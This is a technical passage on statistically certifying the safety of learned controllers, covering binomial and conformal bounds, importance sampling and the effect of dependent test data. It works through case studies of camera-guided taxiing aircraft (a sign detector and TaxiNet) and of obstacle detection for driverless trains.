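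If some runs do leave the safe set, the engineers need the exact binomial bound. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, define it as the largest violation probability e at which k or fewer violations in N runs would still have a probability of at least δ:

Σ C(N, j) e^j (1−e)^(N−j) ≥ δ, summing over j from 0 to k.

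At 95% confidence it gives these values:

| Violations seen | Bound from 30,000 runs | Runs needed to claim 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0×10⁻⁴ | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1.6×10⁻⁴ | 47,400 |
| 2 | 2.1×10⁻⁴ | 63,000 |
| 5 | 3.5×10⁻⁴ | 105,000 |
| 10 | 5.7×10⁻⁴ | 170,000 |

For a two-sided interval, engineers split δ equally between the two ends. Three violations in 30,000 runs then give an interval from 2.1×10⁻⁵ to 2.9×10⁻⁴.

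The last column holds only if the engineers fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose they plan 30,000 runs but extend to 47,400 if they see one violation, hoping to see no more. If the true probability is 10⁻⁴, their chance of making the claim is 7.6%, not 5%. Allowing a second extension to 63,000 raises it to 9.4%. They can correct for this by dividing δ among the planned stopping points before they start.

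Hoeffding's inequality is a more general tool that also works for averages of quantities other than pass or fail, such as the average distance from the taxiway edge. For a quantity between 0 and 1, the true average exceeds the average of N independent samples by t or more with probability at most exp(−2Nt²). To get within t at confidence 1−δ therefore takes

N ≥ ln(1/δ)/(2t²).

For a margin of t = 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality needs 150 million runs, 5,000 times as many as the zero-violation formula. With 30,000 clean runs, it gives a bound of only 0.7%. This bound is loose because the inequality uses only the range of possible results, and a pass-or-fail result that is nearly always "pass" varies much less than that range allows. For a bound of 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality needs only five times as many runs as the zero-violation formula, so it can be adequate for coarse claims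 but not for aviation and rail targets.

### The scenario approach

The formulas above assume that the controller was fixed before the runs. The scenario approach lets engineers use the samples to choose a design and still obtain a guarantee for it. They draw N disturbances and find the best design that meets the safety condition for all of them. If the design has m adjustable numbers and the optimisation problem is convex, the probability that a new disturbance breaks the condition is at most ε, with confidence 1−δ, provided that

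Σ C(N, i) ε^i (1−ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ, summing over i from 0 to m−1.

This is the binomial formula with m−1 in place of the number of violations. Adjusting ten numbers therefore requires as many samples as a separate test with nine violations. For ε = 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, this raises the requirement from 30,000 samples to 157,000.

Training a neural network is a non-convex problem. Mestres and colleagues note that later work gives a similar result for such problems, but the number of parameters would still be an obstacle. With 100,000 weights, the formula above would require about a billion samples at ε = 10⁻⁴. The approach is more useful for choosing a few parameters outside the network, such as a safety margin or the settings of a filter on its commands.

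In Mestres and colleagues' simulation of a four-legged robot, the scenario filter searches at every step for the command closest to the intended one that satisfies the safety condition under each of 113 sampled disturbances. Their filter based on Hoeffding's inequality used 3,252 samples to reach the same target of a 10% violation probability per step at 99% confidence. The scenario filter also tolerated larger disturbances. It first failed to find a command when the standard deviation of the sideways disturbance reached 0.21 m, compared with 0.13 m for the Hoeffding filter. However, it took 80 milliseconds to compute each command, while the Hoeffding filter took 4, in a loop with a step of 100 milliseconds.

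### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a set of past errors into a limit on the next one. Suppose a network estimates an aircraft's sideways position, and engineers want a margin that covers its error. They record the largest error in each of N calibration runs, sort these N values, and take the p-th smallest as the margin, where

p = ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉,

rounded up to a whole number. With 999 runs and ε = 0.01, p is 990. The largest error in the next run then exceeds the margin with probability at most ε.

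If the new run comes from the same source as the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the N+1 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls above place p is at most ε. This proof requires no assumption about the network or the shape of the error distribution. If the aircraft always stays on the pavement when the error is within the margin, the probability of a violation is also at most ε.

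For ε = 10⁻⁴, the method needs 9,999 runs, a third of the number in the zero-violation formula, because its ε is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. The margin is then the largest error in those runs, and there is a 37% chance that the probability of a future run exceeding it is above 10⁻⁴. To be 95% confident that the margin from their own calibration set meets the 10⁻⁴ bound, the engineers need 30,000 runs, as in the zero-violation formula.

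The guarantee also averages over operating conditions. Suppose one taxi in a hundred takes place in fog. If the error exceeds the margin in 0.1% of clear taxis and 90% of foggy ones, the overall rate is just under 1%, so a conformal guarantee with ε = 0.01 holds but puts almost no limit on the rate in fog. The same can happen at an airport with unusual markings. Binomial bounds have the same weakness. If 30,000 clean runs include 300 in fog, the bound is 10⁻⁴ overall but 1% for fog alone.

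The remedy is to calibrate or test each condition separately, which multiplies the work. Twenty airports in four kinds of weather make 80 groups. To claim a bound of 10⁻⁴ for all 80 at once with 95% confidence, engineers can divide δ = 0.05 by 80. Each group then needs about 74,000 runs that all stay inside the safe set, or 5.9 million in total. The claim still doesn't cover conditions the engineers didn't anticipate.

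Feedback also invalidates the ranking argument if engineers build the margin into the controller. The aircraft then steers differently and its camera takes different images, so the old calibration runs no longer come from the same distribution as the new ones. The engineers have to finalize the controller, including its margin, and then test it on fresh runs.

### A certificate from disturbance samples

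Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) combine sampling with barrier certificates in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual name for a guarantee with both a δ and an ε. They assume that engineers know the closed-loop equations but know the disturbance distribution only through M independent samples.

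Their certificate h has the opposite sign convention to the barrier B. It is positive on a set S within the safe set and zero or negative outside the safe set. For a disturbance d, it must satisfy

h(f(x, d)) ≥ γh(x) at every state x in the safe set,

where f gives the next state and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. Wherever this holds, a state in S stays in S at the next step, because h remains positive. A worst-case proof would require the condition for every possible disturbance. Wu and colleagues require it only for the M samples, but still at every state. A solver checks this with sum-of-squares programming, which proves that a polynomial is never negative by writing it as a sum of squares.

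The solver chooses the m coefficients of h, so the scenario approach applies. A simplified version of its formula asks for

M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m).

With confidence 1−δ, the loop then stays in S for k steps with probability at least (1−ε)^k from any starting state in S, where ε applies to a single step.

All the examples use δ = 0.001. In the first, with two state variables, a polynomial of degree 4 has 15 coefficients, so ε = 0.01 takes 4,382 samples. The certificate guarantees a 0.9509 probability of staying in S for five steps, and S covers 65% of the safe set. The computation took nearly eight minutes. A worst-case certificate needed degree 8 and covered only 45% of the safe set. In a predator–prey model, the worst-case method found no certificate, while the sampled method guaranteed a probability of 0.857 over three steps with ε = 0.05. In an example with six state variables and ε =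 0.1, the sampled method covered 97% of the safe set in under two minutes. In three of the ten examples, including a model of a jet engine, the sampled method found no usable set S.

These guarantees cover very short horizons. A ten-minute taxi at ten steps a second has 6,000 steps, so a bound of 10⁻⁴ per taxi requires an ε of 1.7×10⁻⁸ per step. With 15 coefficients, that requires 2.6 billion samples, each of which adds a constraint for the solver. Simulating complete taxis instead requires 69,000 runs, or about 410 million steps, at the same 99.9% confidence. However, the certificate covers every starting state in S, while the bound from simulated runs holds only for the assumed distribution of starting states.

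Wu and colleagues also try two alternatives, whose guarantees cover only one step. One uses VC dimension, a measure of how many patterns a family of functions can fit. In the first example, it requires about 66,000 samples instead of 4,382. The other requires the barrier condition to hold on average instead of for each sample. It adds an allowance τ for sampling error to the expected rise in the barrier. In the jet-engine example, τ was 0.01 and the computed rise was 0.048 per step, against 0.038 with the distribution known. With τ at 0.01, the bound cannot fall below 1% per step. The number of samples needed grows with 1/τ², so reducing τ soon becomes impractical.

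#### The objection to earlier certificates

In several earlier papers, Salamati, Zamani and co-authors also derive barrier certificates from samples. They replace an expected value with an average over the data using Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. Wu and colleagues argue that this step needs further justification.

Chebyshev's inequality applies to a certificate chosen before the samples are drawn, but the solver uses the samples to choose the certificate. Suppose there are 100 candidates, and each has a 1% chance of looking safe on the samples when it isn't. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one unsafe candidate looks safe is 63%. A valid proof has to cover all the candidates at once, as the scenario, VC-dimension and averaging methods do, or check the chosen certificate on fresh samples.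 Wu and colleagues do not show that any of the earlier certificates is false.

The same difficulty limits two of their own results to one step. Those results hold with confidence 1−δ for any single state chosen in advance, but a moving vehicle visits many states, and an unlucky sample may give a false guarantee at some of them.

### Simulating rare violations

Most ordinary runs of a good controller are uneventful. Rare-event simulation spends more of the computing time on the dangerous ones.

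#### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, engineers make dangerous disturbances more frequent and correct the count afterwards. If a run has probability p under the real distribution and q under the altered one, a violation in that run counts as p/q instead of 1. This estimate is right on average provided that the altered distribution can produce every violation that the real one can (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*).

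Suppose an aircraft leaves the taxiway only if the strength of a single gust, which follows a bell curve centred on zero, exceeds five standard deviations. The probability of this is 2.9×10⁻⁷. If the simulator instead draws gusts from a bell curve centred on five standard deviations, the aircraft leaves the taxiway in about half the runs. A thousand runs then estimate the original probability to within about 8%. Ordinary sampling would need about 600 million runs for the same precision.

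The saving is much harder to achieve in a long run, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights at all its steps. If each step's weight has a relative variance of only 1% and the steps are independent, the relative variance of the run's weight is about 10²⁶ after 6,000 steps. Delecki and colleagues therefore train neural networks to choose the altered disturbance based on the current state. In tests on an inverted pendulum, the networks learned to push it the way it was already leaning. The pendulum then fell to both sides in a sample of 200 runs, but never fell in 200 ordinary runs.

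An accurate estimate is not yet a bound with a stated confidence. Weighted violations don't follow the binomial formula, so Dietrich and colleagues derive another bound for them. A share α of their samples comes from a region where they expect failures and the rest from the real distribution, which keeps every weight at or below W = 1/(1−α). Their bound is

ε = Z + √(2V ln(2/δ)/N) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(N−1)),

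where Z is the average weighted violation and V is its sample variance.

The weighted bound was tested on a simulated four-rotor drone with 12 state variables, which had to stay within a range of heights. With a million samples, α = 0.15 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the weighted bound was 0.0138 and the binomial bound 0.0143. A separate estimate from 100 million samples put the true probability of failure at about 0.0137. The improvement over the binomial bound is small, and the test did not involve rare failures, since about one run in 73 failed.

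When violations are very rare, the formula for weighted runs can't give a much smaller bound than plain counting. At 95% confidence, its last term alone is at least 8.6/N, while plain counting with no violations gives 3/N. A tighter inequality would help only a little, because engineers may overlook a whole region of failures, and then only the samples from the real distribution can help find it. In the drone test, some failures did occur outside the expected region. A supplier who claims a bound of 10⁻⁹ from a thousand weighted runs therefore needs an argument from physics that failures can't occur outside the expected region.

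#### Splitting

Splitting copies the runs that come closest to a violation and leaves the disturbances unchanged. *Girsanov Reweighting for Uncertainty Propagation in Rare-Event Kinetics* (2026), a paper on rare events in physical chemistry, gives the underlying formula, in which the probability of the rare event is the product of the probabilities of reaching each intermediate level from the one before.

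For a taxiing aircraft, the levels could be increasing distances from the centreline. Suppose there are six, the last is the edge of the pavement, and a run has a 10% chance of reaching the first level and a 10% chance of getting from each level to the next. The violation probability is then 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 runs per level, started from states saved at the previous level, engineers could estimate it to within roughly 23%. Ordinary sampling would need about 18 million runs for that accuracy, three thousand times the 6,000 used here.

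The efficiency of splitting depends strongly on where the levels are, as *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) points out. Adaptive versions set the levels during the simulation. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025), which applies the method to financial derivatives, describes how the algorithm shifts computing effort step by step to the runs that have come closest to the rare event.

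Splitting works well when danger builds up gradually, as when several gusts push an aircraft off course. It helps less when an aircraft is close to the centreline and its camera-based controller misreads one wet patch and turns sharply towards the grass. Distance from the centreline does not predict that failure, so an algorithm that uses distance to choose which runs to copy will not copy this one in time.

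### Finding failures without estimating their probability

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) divides safety validation into three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the total probability of failure. Only the third task can provide evidence for ε.

Adaptive stress testing, which researchers have applied to ACAS X, belongs to the second group. It searches for the most probable disturbances that cause a failure. Delecki and colleagues note that such searches tend to settle on one failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. Suppose a search finds a failing run with a probability of 10⁻¹². The total failure probability is 10⁻¹² if that is the only failing run, and 10⁻⁶ if there are a million equally likely ones. A search that finds nothing doesn't give an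 upper bound either, because it may have missed failures.

These searches are still useful in a safety case because a single failure within the claimed conditions disproves a claim that no failures exist there. It also shows engineers what to fix or where to aim importance sampling.

Moss and colleagues combine all three tasks in one algorithm and apply it to a neural network that detects runways. Each test is a simulated image defined by the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway. After each test, the algorithm updates a statistical model of where the network fails and uses it to choose the next test. Finally, it estimates the failure probability from the model, which takes much less computation to run than the simulator. Moss and colleagues, two of them from Xwing, report that this work supplements the FAA certification of learned components for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The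 binomial formula does not account for errors in the statistical model, so a safety case that needs a confidence level should add independent runs of the real detector. The two test variables also can't describe rain, glare or worn runway markings.

### Reused data and dependent runs

Testing several controllers and keeping the best invalidates the ordinary bound. Suppose a supplier tests 20 controllers, each with a true violation probability of 10⁻⁴, on 30,000 runs each. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one controller has no violations is 64%. Dividing δ by 20 corrects for this and raises the requirement to about 60,000 clean runs per controller. Alternatively, the supplier can choose a controller by any method and then test it on 30,000 fresh runs.

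Retraining on the failures found in a test is harder to correct for, because nobody can list all the controllers that might have resulted. The old runs are now training data, so the supplier needs new ones. Alternatively, an independent assessor could keep the test runs secret and report only "pass" or "fail". Dividing δ by the maximum number of attempts is then enough, because the supplier learns nothing else from a failed attempt, but this correction no longer works if the assessor also hands over the failing runs.

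Importance sampling needs the same separation. Engineers can use early runs to learn where failures occur, but they should then fix the altered distribution and compute the bound from new samples.

Mestres and colleagues point out that when a filter uses a set of sampled disturbances to choose its command during operation, the predicted outcomes for those disturbances are no longer independent, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly. They avoid this problem by requiring a form of the safety condition in which the random terms don't contain the command, which lets them apply the inequality to those terms separately.

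Dependent runs make a sample look larger than it is. Suppose a supplier records the weather and light on 300 days and simulates 100 taxi runs from each recording. If a hard day causes violations in most of its runs, the 30,000 runs contain little more information than 300 independent ones. A conservative correction is to count days instead of runs. If no day has a violation, the probability that a new day's 100 runs include one is at most 1% at 95% confidence. The same bound holds for the average violation probability per run, which can't exceed the probability per day. This bound is a hundred times weaker than the 10⁻⁴ the supplier would have claimed by treating all 30,000 runs as independent.

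A gust lasts several seconds, so ten wind readings a second for ten minutes do not give 6,000 independent samples of the disturbance. Wu and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the disturbance at each step is independent of the one before. Engineers can sometimes meet this assumption by treating the current wind as another state variable and only its random changes as the disturbance, but this makes the model larger.

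## Aircraft guided by cameras on the ground

Camera images taken a tenth of a second apart are usually even less independent than wind readings, because the same sun, dirt and faded paint appear in all of them. Two studies of taxiing aircraft show how much this matters when engineers turn test results on single images into a probability for a whole system. Pai starts with a limit on how often a warning system may fail and derives the share of images its network may misread. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses the share of images a network misread in tests to calculate the probability that the aircraft it guides leaves the taxiway.

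### From a limit per flight hour to a miss rate per image

Pai's system, which detects no-entry signs beside the taxiway, can brake the aircraft as well as warn the crew, but he analyses only the warning. The pilots still have to look out for signs, so a missing warning counts only as a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. If the aircraft relied on the automatic braking, a missed sign could be classed as more severe, with a much lower limit.

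Pai adapts the system and its safety assessment from an earlier study by Dmitriev and colleagues. They treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function, but Pai treats it as a malfunction because the warning can fail to appear while all the equipment works. He keeps the earlier study's allocation of 4×10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs, or 2×10⁻⁴ for each of two signs. He also calls 2×10⁻⁴ the limit per taxi operation, which is equivalent if the aircraft meets one sign on its way to the runway and one on its way back.

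The next step is to decide how many images the system has for each sign. At 30 knots the aircraft covers 15.4 metres a second. It travels 46 metres if the pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and another 20 while braking at 6 m/s². The system has to detect signs from up to 85 metres away, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for detection. Pai uses 12 images per sign, so the camera has to supply about ten a second.

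The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. It therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more. If each image is an independent trial with miss rate p, then

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1−p)^(12−i), summing over i from 7 to 12.

For a miss rate of p = 0.1, the term for exactly 7 misses is 4.7×10⁻⁵, the term for 8 is 3.2×10⁻⁶, and the rest are negligible. The total is 5.0×10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget, and it reaches the full budget of 2×10⁻⁴ at p = 0.124. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in tests and at most 0.124 in the long run. Dmitriev and colleagues had used a different distribution and allowed a miss rate of 0.19 with a threshold of five images. The binomial formula gives 4.0×10⁻⁴ for that combination, twice the budget.

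A test set has to be large enough to distinguish 0.1 from 0.124. Pai takes half the difference, 0.012, as the permitted sampling error and accepts a probability of 0.001 that the error is larger. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

N ≥ ln(2/0.001)/(2 × 0.012²),

or at least 26,393 independent samples. Pai notes that this is pessimistic and that a normal approximation would need fewer. For a miss rate near 0.1, it would need about 6,800.

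### When the misses come together

All 12 images come from the same 1.2 seconds, so a reflection or a dirty lens could easily spoil every one of them. Suppose glare hides the sign throughout one taxi operation in 1,000 and the network never misses a sign otherwise. The network would then miss only 0.1% of images, a hundredth of the rate Pai allows, but the system would still miss the sign in one taxi operation in 1,000, which is five times the budget. Any other mistakes by the network could only raise that probability.

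Less extreme misses can also exceed the budget. The table's two middle rows assume that the miss rate varies from sign to sign, with an average of 0.1. The rate follows a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1.

| How the misses occur | Average miss rate per image | Probability of missing the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at the same rate for every sign | 0.1 | 5.0×10⁻⁵ |
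| Rate varies between signs, standard deviation 0.03 | 0.1 | 1.8×10⁻⁴ |
| Rate varies between signs, standard deviation 0.095 | 0.1 | 8.1×10⁻³ |
| Only in glare, which hides one sign in 1,000 | 0.001 | 10⁻³ |

With a standard deviation of 0.03, most signs have a miss rate between 0.05 and 0.15, and the system uses nearly the whole budget. With a standard deviation of 0.095, it exceeds the budget by a factor of forty. A test that reports only the average would give the same score of 0.1 for each of the first three rows.

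Assuming independence also makes strict targets look easier to meet than they are. If a hazard assessment cut the budget from 2×10⁻⁴ to 2×10⁻⁸, the binomial formula would require the miss rate to fall only from 0.124 to 0.031. The system would then seem 10,000 times safer with a network that misses a quarter as often. If the remaining misses come from glare that lasts for a whole approach, the system would be only four times safer.

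Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent but defends the assumption in two ways. First, he uses the binomial formula only to set requirements, and engineers must then verify the finished component with realistic, dependent images. Second, he argues that random behaviour lies between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst, in which it is always wrong. On this view, requirements derived for random behaviour are the minimum, and any network that meets them also meets the safety objective.

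The glare example contradicts the second argument if "requirements" means the ones for single images, since that network meets them easily and still misses too many signs. But Pai's list includes a requirement that the component miss a sign in fewer than 2×10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, which the network would fail. The first argument is sound, provided the verification covers complete approaches to signs.

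Testing that requirement directly at 95% confidence takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign. Whether the 26,393 samples are enough depends on what each sample is. If they are single images from sequences of 12, they cover only about 2,200 approaches, and the bound is 1.4×10⁻³, seven times the budget, even if the system confirms every sign. If each sample is a full sequence of 12 images from a different approach, the samples are enough to show that the system meets the budget, even with one missed sign. The approaches also need to include glare, rain and dirt as often as real operations do. Durand and colleagues recommend adding rare cases to the test set and weighting them by how likely they are in operation, which would let testers film more approaches in glare than airlines normally encounter.

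### TaxiNet in a closed loop

TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system, estimates from each camera image how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading differs from the centreline's direction. A conventional controller uses both estimates to steer, so TaxiNet's errors affect the next image, unlike those of the sign detector, which does not steer. In tests on 11,108 images, TaxiNet's average error was 1.2 metres in position and 7.9 degrees in heading.

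Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the 16-metre width of the taxiway into five bands of 3.2 metres, and headings within 35 degrees of the centreline into three ranges of about 23 degrees. The aircraft leaves the safe set if it is more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away, because it would be hard to bring back from that angle. For each true band and range, they count how often TaxiNet reported each of the possible answers. These are the results for heading:

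| True heading | TaxiNet reports left | TaxiNet reports straight | TaxiNet reports right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

The measured frequencies replace both the camera and the network. At each step, the analysis draws a position and a heading estimate at random from the rows for the aircraft's true state. The controller chooses left, right or straight ahead, and a simple motion model updates the aircraft's band and heading range. This makes the loop a Markov model with a few states. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then computes the probability of reaching an error state in less than 0.1 seconds, even with a horizon setting of 30. The model's size depends on the number of bands and ranges, not on the number of weights in the network.

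For an aircraft that starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, nearly all the risk of leaving the taxiway within three moves comes from one sequence of mistakes.

1. TaxiNet misreads the image and the controller steers right, with probability 0.266. The aircraft is now one band to the right and pointing right.
2. TaxiNet again misreads the image, so the controller goes straight ahead instead of turning back, with probability 0.199. The aircraft is now in the outermost band.
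3. The same thing happens once more, with probability 0.172, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

The product is 0.0091. The corresponding sequence on the left has a probability of only 0.00006, because TaxiNet rarely misreads a left heading. Developers can therefore see from the model that they should collect more images in which the aircraft points right.

#### Adding a guard

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried a runtime guard, which rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. They derived its rules by training decision trees on the values of TaxiNet's internal neurons for a separate set of 5,554 images. The rules identify patterns associated with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. On the main test set, the guard rejected 1,983 images, or 17.9%. Rejecting them raised the share of correct position bands from 62% to 66%, and the share of correct heading ranges from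 70% to 76%.

The published error frequencies give the following probabilities. Horizon settings of 4 and 30 in the model allow 3 and 29 moves.

| Event | Moves | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft leaves the taxiway | 3 | 0.0091 | 0.0040 |
| Aircraft leaves the taxiway | 29 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Heading exceeds 35 degrees | 3 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| Heading exceeds 35 degrees | 29 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

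A run ends when either event occurs, so an aircraft that turns too far can't later count as leaving the taxiway. The probability of leaving the safe set within 29 moves is therefore the sum of the two events' probabilities, about 0.46 without the guard and 0.27 with it.

These figures do not describe how often a real aircraft would leave a taxiway. One wrong command in the model can move the aircraft 3.2 metres sideways and turn it into the next heading range, whereas a real aircraft would hardly move before the next image arrived. The moves also have no stated duration, so nobody can convert the results into a probability per taxi or per hour. The comparison between the two versions is more informative, but it also depends on the motion model.

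When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, up to ten in total, before it aborts or goes to a fail-safe state. If rejections are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 3×10⁻⁸. If they all come from dirt on the lens, every new image is rejected too, and the probability could be as high as 0.179. The model also assumes that the aircraft stays still while the camera takes new images. At ten images a second, nine more images would take 0.9 seconds, in which a real aircraft flying at 30 knots would travel 14 metres.

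#### How certain are the probabilities?

The error frequencies come from a finite number of images, so Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to compute confidence intervals for the final probabilities, at confidence levels from 95% to 99%. They covered only three moves because FACT could not finish the analysis for more moves within two hours. The intervals were narrower with the guard than without it.

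Sampling error is fairly small. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.008 to 0.010 for the probability that the unguarded aircraft leaves the taxiway in three moves. FACT's intervals are more conservative because they allow for errors in all the measured frequencies at once. Both calculations treat the 11,108 images as independent, so they understate the uncertainty if many came from the same few taxi runs.

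To save computing time, Păsăreanu and colleagues left out mistakes that never occurred in the tests. For instance, in 398 images of an aircraft on the far left, TaxiNet never reported that it was on the right. At 95% confidence, it could still do so in up to 0.75% of such cases. Allowing for this would add about 2×10⁻⁵ to the probability of leaving the taxiway on the left. That makes little difference to a total of 0.0091, and a trial with a shorter horizon also showed little effect. An addition of that size would matter a great deal in a safety case with a target of 10⁻⁶.

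Dependence between images has a much larger effect than sampling error. The Markov model draws a fresh estimate at every step, so three misreadings in a row have a probability of 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172. If the same bad light caused all three, their joint probability could be as high as 0.172, nineteen times the calculated value, with the same measured frequencies. The confidence intervals do not account for this possibility, and more images of the same kind would not reveal it unless the testers kept them in order.

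Some evidence suggests that bad stretches can be long. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, trained a second model to predict the position error of a similar taxiing network. In one simulated run at noon in clear weather, the conditions in which the taxiing network had been trained, the second model was highly uncertain for about the first 350 images and accurate for the next 850. Some of the actual errors in the first stretch fell outside the predicted range. They suspect gaps in the second model's training data, so the run does not prove that the taxiing network performed badly throughout that stretch, but it does show that the reliability of an estimate can change for hundreds of images at a time.

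### Later work on centreline following

Analysing each kind of weather and light separately would remove part of the dependence problem. Suppose an aircraft leaves the taxiway after three misreadings, each with an average probability of 0.2. If the misreadings are independent, the probability of all three is 0.008. But if the misreading probability is 0.35 in half of all taxis and 0.05 in the other half, the probability is 0.0215, even if misreadings are independent within each taxi. Engineers get the right answer by running the model separately for each group and averaging the results, rather than averaging the error frequencies first. Păsăreanu and colleagues planned to combine proofs from different scenarios. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) takes up this idea and keeps the same five position bands, three heading ranges and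 error state for TaxiNet.

Other researchers keep the network in the loop and replace only the camera. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes how, in 2022, Katz and colleagues trained an image generator on pictures from the X-Plane flight simulator, then reduced it to a smaller network that verification tools could handle. The tools checked the combined system from 128 × 128 cells of starting positions and headings. With this approach, engineers don't have to summarise the network as a table of errors, but they have to trust the generator, which had only two numbers to represent everything that can change in an image when the aircraft stays in the same place. The 2026 study proposes a different image model and compares its output with unseen taxiing images. However, it runs its verification procedure only on a separate braking problem,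 so it gives no new violation probability for taxiing.

A third approach estimates the aircraft's true position while it taxis. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, built a statistical model in which the position at each moment depends on the previous position and on the network's previous estimates. The model, which also includes a check for unusual images, gives the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline at a given moment. This is useful for deciding when to intervene, but it is not a violation probability, which would measure how often an aircraft strays at least once during a taxi.

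In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) use the network's recent outputs and the operating conditions to forecast the aircraft's distance from the centreline. Their monitor raises a warning if the pessimistic end of the forecast exceeds 5 metres. Because the forecast uses a history of outputs, it can detect a run of related errors. The method does not bound how often the aircraft would leave the taxiway.

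### What a safety case would need from each method

Pai's method uses a target to derive a requirement for the supplier of the network. Păsăreanu and colleagues derive a violation probability for a finished network, but they have no target to compare it with. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) gives an illustrative target for a similar system: at most 10⁻⁶ departures from the side of the runway per taxi operation.

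The probability of 0.0091 for three moves is about 9,000 times that target. If successive errors were independent, developers could meet the target by making each of the three misreadings 21 times rarer. If one lasting condition caused all three, that condition would have to become about 170,000 times rarer. An applicant who uses either method to set a network's requirements therefore needs to know how errors cluster before deciding how accurate the network must be.

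Denney and Pai's design supports the network with monitoring, redundancy, a switch to another controller or source of position estimates, and emergency braking, so the network does not have to meet the target alone. In their example of a wet runway at dusk, something obscures the centreline in 5% of taxis, and disengaging the network's perception succeeds in 24 of 32 tests. If obscured markings and failed disengagement are independent, they coincide in 1.25% of taxis. The remaining safeguards would have to keep the aircraft on the runway in all but one in 12,500 of these. This calculation needs the same care as the one for successive images, because rain that hides the markings may also make the brakes less effective.

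To use Pai's requirement in a safety case, an applicant would need evidence from complete approaches to signs and data to support the assumption of two signs per flight. The analysis also has to cover false warnings. Pai leaves out both false warnings and other objects that look like no-entry signs, and says this makes his present requirements too optimistic. Lowering the confirmation threshold would help the system catch more signs but also make false warnings more frequent.

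An applicant who used the TaxiNet analysis would first have to give each move a duration and check the motion model against a real aircraft. The error frequencies should also count position and heading errors jointly. Păsăreanu and colleagues treat the two errors as independent to keep the model simple, but glare that hides the centreline could easily disturb both estimates at once. They note that the same method can use a joint table, which would have 15 rows instead of 8 and would need more images to fill.

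Recordings of complete taxi operations could serve both analyses if the testers keep the images in order and label each one with the weather, light and aircraft's true position. Engineers could directly count the signs missed on each approach. For the steering network, they could measure how often one wrong estimate follows another and add the current visibility to the state of the Markov model. The recordings would still not show how the aircraft behaves after a wrong steering command, because the images come only from the path the aircraft took. For that, the applicant needs a simulator that produces realistic images from other positions, or supervised taxi tests with the network in control.

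## Obstacle detection for driverless trains

A driverless train can leave its safe set if its detection system misses an obstacle on the track and the train fails to stop before reaching it. A misread image can't steer the train off course, as it can a taxiing aircraft, because the train follows its rails.

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) calculates that a system using only cameras would miss an obstacle about 3.4×10⁻¹⁰ times per hour, roughly 300 times lower than the paper's target. The calculation multiplies the error rates of six image-processing channels, so the result holds only if the channels almost never miss the same obstacle for the same reason.

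### Why open lines need learned perception

Rail engineers classify train operation by grade of automation (GoA), which depends on what staff still do. At GoA 1 a driver controls the train, and protection equipment can apply the brakes. At GoA 2 a computer starts and stops the train while a driver watches the track. At GoA 3 the train has an attendant but no driver, and at GoA 4 it runs without staff on board.

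Paris has run a driverless (GoA 4) metro line since 1998, as Peleska, Brüning and colleagues note in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023). Designers of such lines can neglect unexpected obstacles because tunnels, fences and platform screen doors keep people and objects off the track. On an open line, cars get stuck on level crossings, trees fall and people walk across the rails. Signalling keeps trains apart, but generally only the driver sees these obstacles.

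A detector that replaces the driver has to recognise objects of almost any shape, in any light, and decide whether each one is on the train's own track or beside it. Nobody can write rules for every image, so Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, consider traditional automation insufficient and turn to machine learning. Detectors developed for cars don't transfer directly, because trains need much more distance to stop. At 120 km/h and a deceleration of 0.7 m/s², a train needs almost 800 metres.

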